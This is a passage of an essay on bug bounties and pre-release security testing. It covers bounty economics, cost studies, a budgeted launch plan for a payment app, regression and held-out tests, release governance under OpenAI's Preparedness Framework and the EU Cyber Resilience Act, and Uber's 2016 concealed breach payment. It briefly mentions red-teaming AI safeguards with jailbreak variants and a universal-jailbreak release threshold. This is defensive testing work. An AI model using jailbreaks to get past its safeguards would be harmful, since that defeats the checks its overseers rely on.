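The most controversial result in the 2024 version is that developers with bounties release earlier, with more potential vulnerabilities, because honest finders will catch some of them afterwards. The 2026 revision limits this result to developers that can check reports and deliver repairs quickly. Slow repairs or a flood of poor reports can cancel the advantage of an early release.

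The revised version concludes that bounties complement strong internal testing and don't replace it. This advice is sensible but depends mostly on practical problems that the basic model leaves out. Under the equations alone, a bounty is a reason to skip the last weeks of testing.

Little of this applies directly before release. Gal-Or and colleagues place the bounty after launch and mention preview tests only as a specialised exception. A closed preview with play money has no attackers to beat, so the reward formula, which divides by the number of attackers, is undefined. The bounty then works like any other testing, by lowering the chance that a severe flaw remains at launch.

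The model's case for inviting a small group still applies. With ten attackers, the best number of honest experts in the model is about five, because each expert has less reason to search as the group grows.

### What real programmes cost

Published comparisons make bounties look cheap partly because they leave out staff time. For Hack the Pentagon, the U.S. Digital Service divides the $150,000 contract by 138 flaws and gets less than $1,100 per flaw. The contract included HackerOne's sorting of reports, which the Department of Defense says normally takes hundreds of hours. It apparently didn't include the department's own repair team, which stood by throughout, or the time officials spent on daily calls and legal questions.

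If each repair took 30 hours at $75 an hour, fixing 138 flaws would have cost about $310,000, twice as much as the contract. An audit that found the same flaws would have required the same repairs, so leaving repair costs out of the comparison doesn't favour the bounty. But an agency that copied the programme with a budget of $150,000 would run out of money before it had fixed half the flaws.

In remarks published by the Belfer Center, Defense Secretary Ash Carter said that the department usually hired an outside firm. Officials therefore had real prices on which to base their estimate of more than $1 million for an audit, but without a published scope, nobody can check whether the two purchases were comparable.

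*An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (Walshe and Simpson, 2020) compared the cost of bounty programmes with that of hiring. It divided the total cost listed for each programme in HackerOne's directory by the programme's age. The average was $230 a day, or $83,950 a year, for about 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical. A London software engineer cost $65,133 in the first year, including recruitment. The average programme therefore cost more than one engineer but less than two.

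That average is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of $126 to $334 a day, or about $46,000 to $122,000 a year, so the average programme might cost less than one engineer or nearly as much as two. A few programmes cost far more than the rest. Oath, an internet company, spent almost $1 million a year. The figure for an engineer's cost is probably too low because it leaves out pensions, taxes and equipment.

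A larger problem is that the calculation leaves out staff time for triage and repair. Suppose 15% of reports are valid, so the company receives 156 valid reports and 884 others. If triage takes one hour per report and each repair takes 30 hours, the company needs about 5,700 hours of work a year, or nearly three full-time employees. Many of the flaws were minor, but even at ten hours per repair, the work would take 2,600 hours. A company that runs a bounty instead of hiring engineers may therefore still need to hire them.

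Walshe and Simpson also point out that they didn't measure how many flaws an engineer finds or prevents. An engineer who moves every permission check to one place may prevent more flaws than a year of reports would reveal. The study shows roughly what companies paid testers, but not whether they would have done better to spend that money on staff.

### A plan for the payment app

The plan below has a budget of $200,000 and a launch date of 7 June 2027. It uses invented prices of $75 an hour for staff time and $1,500 a day for hired testers.

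| Dates in 2027 | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 March | Threat model, design review, scanners and fuzzing (240 staff hours) | $18,000 |
| 15–26 March | Penetration test by two hired testers | $30,000 |
| 29 March–16 April | First repairs and retests (240 staff hours) | $18,000 |
| 19 April–7 May | Invited bounty on the preview build, with up to $60,000 in rewards and $10,000 for a platform | $70,000 |
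| 19 April–14 May | Triage of about 80 reports (160 staff hours) | $12,000 |
| 17 May–4 June | Second repairs (240 staff hours) and a three-day retest by the hired firm | $27,000 |
| Throughout | Reserve | $25,000 |

Rewards make up less than a third of the budget, and the company's own staff cost slightly more. The two repair periods matter most for the schedule. Each gives two engineers time to fix about eight flaws. Without the first, the company would pay bounty hunters for flaws the penetration test had already found.

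The company invites twenty testers and divides them into four groups of five. The first group tests sign-in and account recovery, the second transfers, the third refunds and cancellations, and the fourth statements and staff pages. The company pays $15,000 for any of the three results in its scope and $3,000 for lesser valid flaws. By the earlier estimate, $15,000 is just enough to make a 40-hour search worthwhile when five people compete.

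The company needs rules for stopping, and it should write them before the first report arrives, when nobody yet has a reason to bend them:

- The bounty opens on 19 April only if engineers have fixed and retested every serious flaw from the penetration test.
- It pauses when eight confirmed flaws are waiting for repair, or when rewards reach $60,000. The company still pays for valid reports sent before the pause, using the reserve if necessary.
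- It closes on 7 May only if every group has logged at least 60 hours and nobody has found a new serious flaw in the last seven days. Otherwise the bounty and the launch both move back a week.
- If the company has to extend it twice, the engineers stop patching individual flaws and review the design of the part that keeps failing.

The minimum hours keep the company from concluding that the app is secure when few testers were working on it. Even a week of real testing that finds no serious flaws is only modest evidence of security. If testers spend 150 hours on the app that week, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one serious flaw per 50 hours.

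Suppose a tester reports on 5 May that the app sometimes refunds a cancelled transfer twice. The bounty then runs until 14 May and the launch moves to 14 June. The delay will annoy the sales team, but the flaw could have let thieves empty the company's accounts. The engineers also have to ask why they missed it, since they had fixed the double refund only two weeks earlier.

### Turning each find into a permanent test

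The engineers had kept the script for the double refund as a regression test, which runs automatically on every new version to check that an old flaw hasn't returned. To build such a test, a programmer runs the tester's script on the faulty version to confirm that the test fails, then on the repaired version to confirm that it passes. A test that passes on the faulty version is useless, and nobody would notice without running it there.

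If the double refund appears in only 5% of attempts, a single run will probably miss it. Sixty runs have about a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, so the company should repeat the test at least 60 times on every version.

The first repair only made the refund page reject a second request while an earlier one was still in progress. The page for cancelled transfers used separate code with the same weakness, but the test passed because it never touched that page.

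A better test checks the rule that the flaw broke. For the payment app, that rule might be that a customer never gets back more than they paid. The test sends thousands of refunds, cancellations and disputes in random order, many at the same moment, and compares the balances afterwards. It would have found the problem with cancelled transfers before the bounty hunter did. It can still miss a flaw involving a feature that nobody included in the test, such as gift cards.

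Programmers also tend to write repairs that pass the tests they can see. The company can check for this with a held-out test. The triager writes ten variations on the reported attack, gives five to the programmer and withholds the other five. If the repaired app blocks all five that the programmer saw but only three of the others, the repair is probably too narrow. The programmer will then need to see the variations that succeeded, so the triager should write new ones to test the next attempt.

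The same split works for a jailbreak. A developer can train its safeguards on some versions of the attack and retest them on the others.

### Who decides, and what blocks a release

The head of product usually loses most from a delay and the head of security usually gets the blame for a breach, so neither should decide alone whether to release. In the payment company, the head of security could write a recommendation that lists every open flaw, and the chief executive could then decide in writing. If the chief executive overrules the recommendation, the board should receive both documents before launch.

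The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides the work similarly. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. If a model reaches the framework's "High" capability level, OpenAI may not deploy it until the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

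The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to the judgment of the people who want to launch the model. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly and it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. One argument for this exception is that a company's caution achieves less when another company's model already poses the same danger. But the exception weakens the rule most when competition is strongest. A developer could make its rule firmer by specifying in advance a result that would block release, such as an expert team finding a universal jailbreak within 100 hours.

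The payment company can be more specific, because it knows what its app must never do. Any of the following should block the launch:

- A confirmed flaw lets someone achieve one of the three results in the bounty's scope.
- Engineers have repaired a serious flaw, but nobody has retested it on the exact build that customers will receive.
- A report that claims a serious result is still waiting for triage.
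- Nobody has tested a part of the app that handles money or personal data.
- The company has no way to deliver an urgent repair, or nobody on duty to write one.

Lesser flaws needn't block the launch if someone senior accepts each one in writing, with a reason and a repair date. Without a date, nobody has to revisit the flaw, and it can easily stay open for years.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes part of this list a legal requirement. From 11 December 2027, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU must supply them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also test products regularly, keep a list of each product's components, publish a disclosure policy, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Most of these duties would not apply at first to an app launched in June 2027, but they would apply if the app changed substantially after the December deadline.

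Because the rule covers only known flaws, a company could be tempted to look less hard for new ones. Companies also have a duty to test regularly, which limits this, but regulators will have to decide how much testing is enough. A company that runs a bounty should at least expect regulators to ask for its list of open reports.

The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A company that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty doesn't cover a flaw that a good-faith tester reports and nobody has exploited. Companies therefore have to record honestly which kind of report they have received, since a dishonest company could try to avoid the duty by calling an attacker a tester.

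### Uber's payment of 2016

Uber did this before the Act existed. On 14 November 2016, hackers emailed its chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, and demanded a large payment to delete data they had stolen. Ten days earlier, Sullivan had testified to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating Uber's security after a similar breach in 2014. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (2022), Sullivan told a subordinate to say outside the security group that "this investigation does not exist".

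Uber's bounty had a nominal limit of $10,000 and had never paid close to $100,000, according to court documents quoted by the security association ASIS. In December, Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin before it knew their real names. The hackers signed an agreement that described the theft as research into vulnerabilities and falsely stated that they had taken no data. Sullivan told the chief executive, but not the general counsel, about the agreement. The hackers later broke into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to extort money from it too.

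A new chief executive discovered the truth in 2017, dismissed Sullivan and made the breach public. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (Dissent, 2025).

Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) and upheld the conviction, because authorisation depends on whether someone has permission at the moment of access. The court noted that the opposite rule would also endanger honest testers, since a company could withdraw permission after they had finished. It left open whether a bounty's rules can give testers permission in advance. In March 2026, Sullivan asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the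 case, and the Court scheduled the petition for its conference of 25 June.

An exceptional flaw may justify paying more than the published limit. Uber's failure was to let the people who wanted to hide the breach also classify it as a bounty report and arrange the payment. According to the JOLT Digest, Uber's later chief information security officer admitted to the Senate that the payment was inconsistent with the bounty programme. The FTC (2018) then required Uber to keep certain records of bounty reports about unauthorised access to consumers' data.

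The payment company should separate those powers before it opens its bounty. If someone takes more data than the rules allow, or demands money to delete it, the case should go to the lawyers and the team that handles breaches. The finance department should refuse any reward above the published maximum unless the general counsel has read the original report and signed for the payment. At Uber, this rule would have required a lawyer who was dealing with the FTC's investigation to read the hackers' emails.
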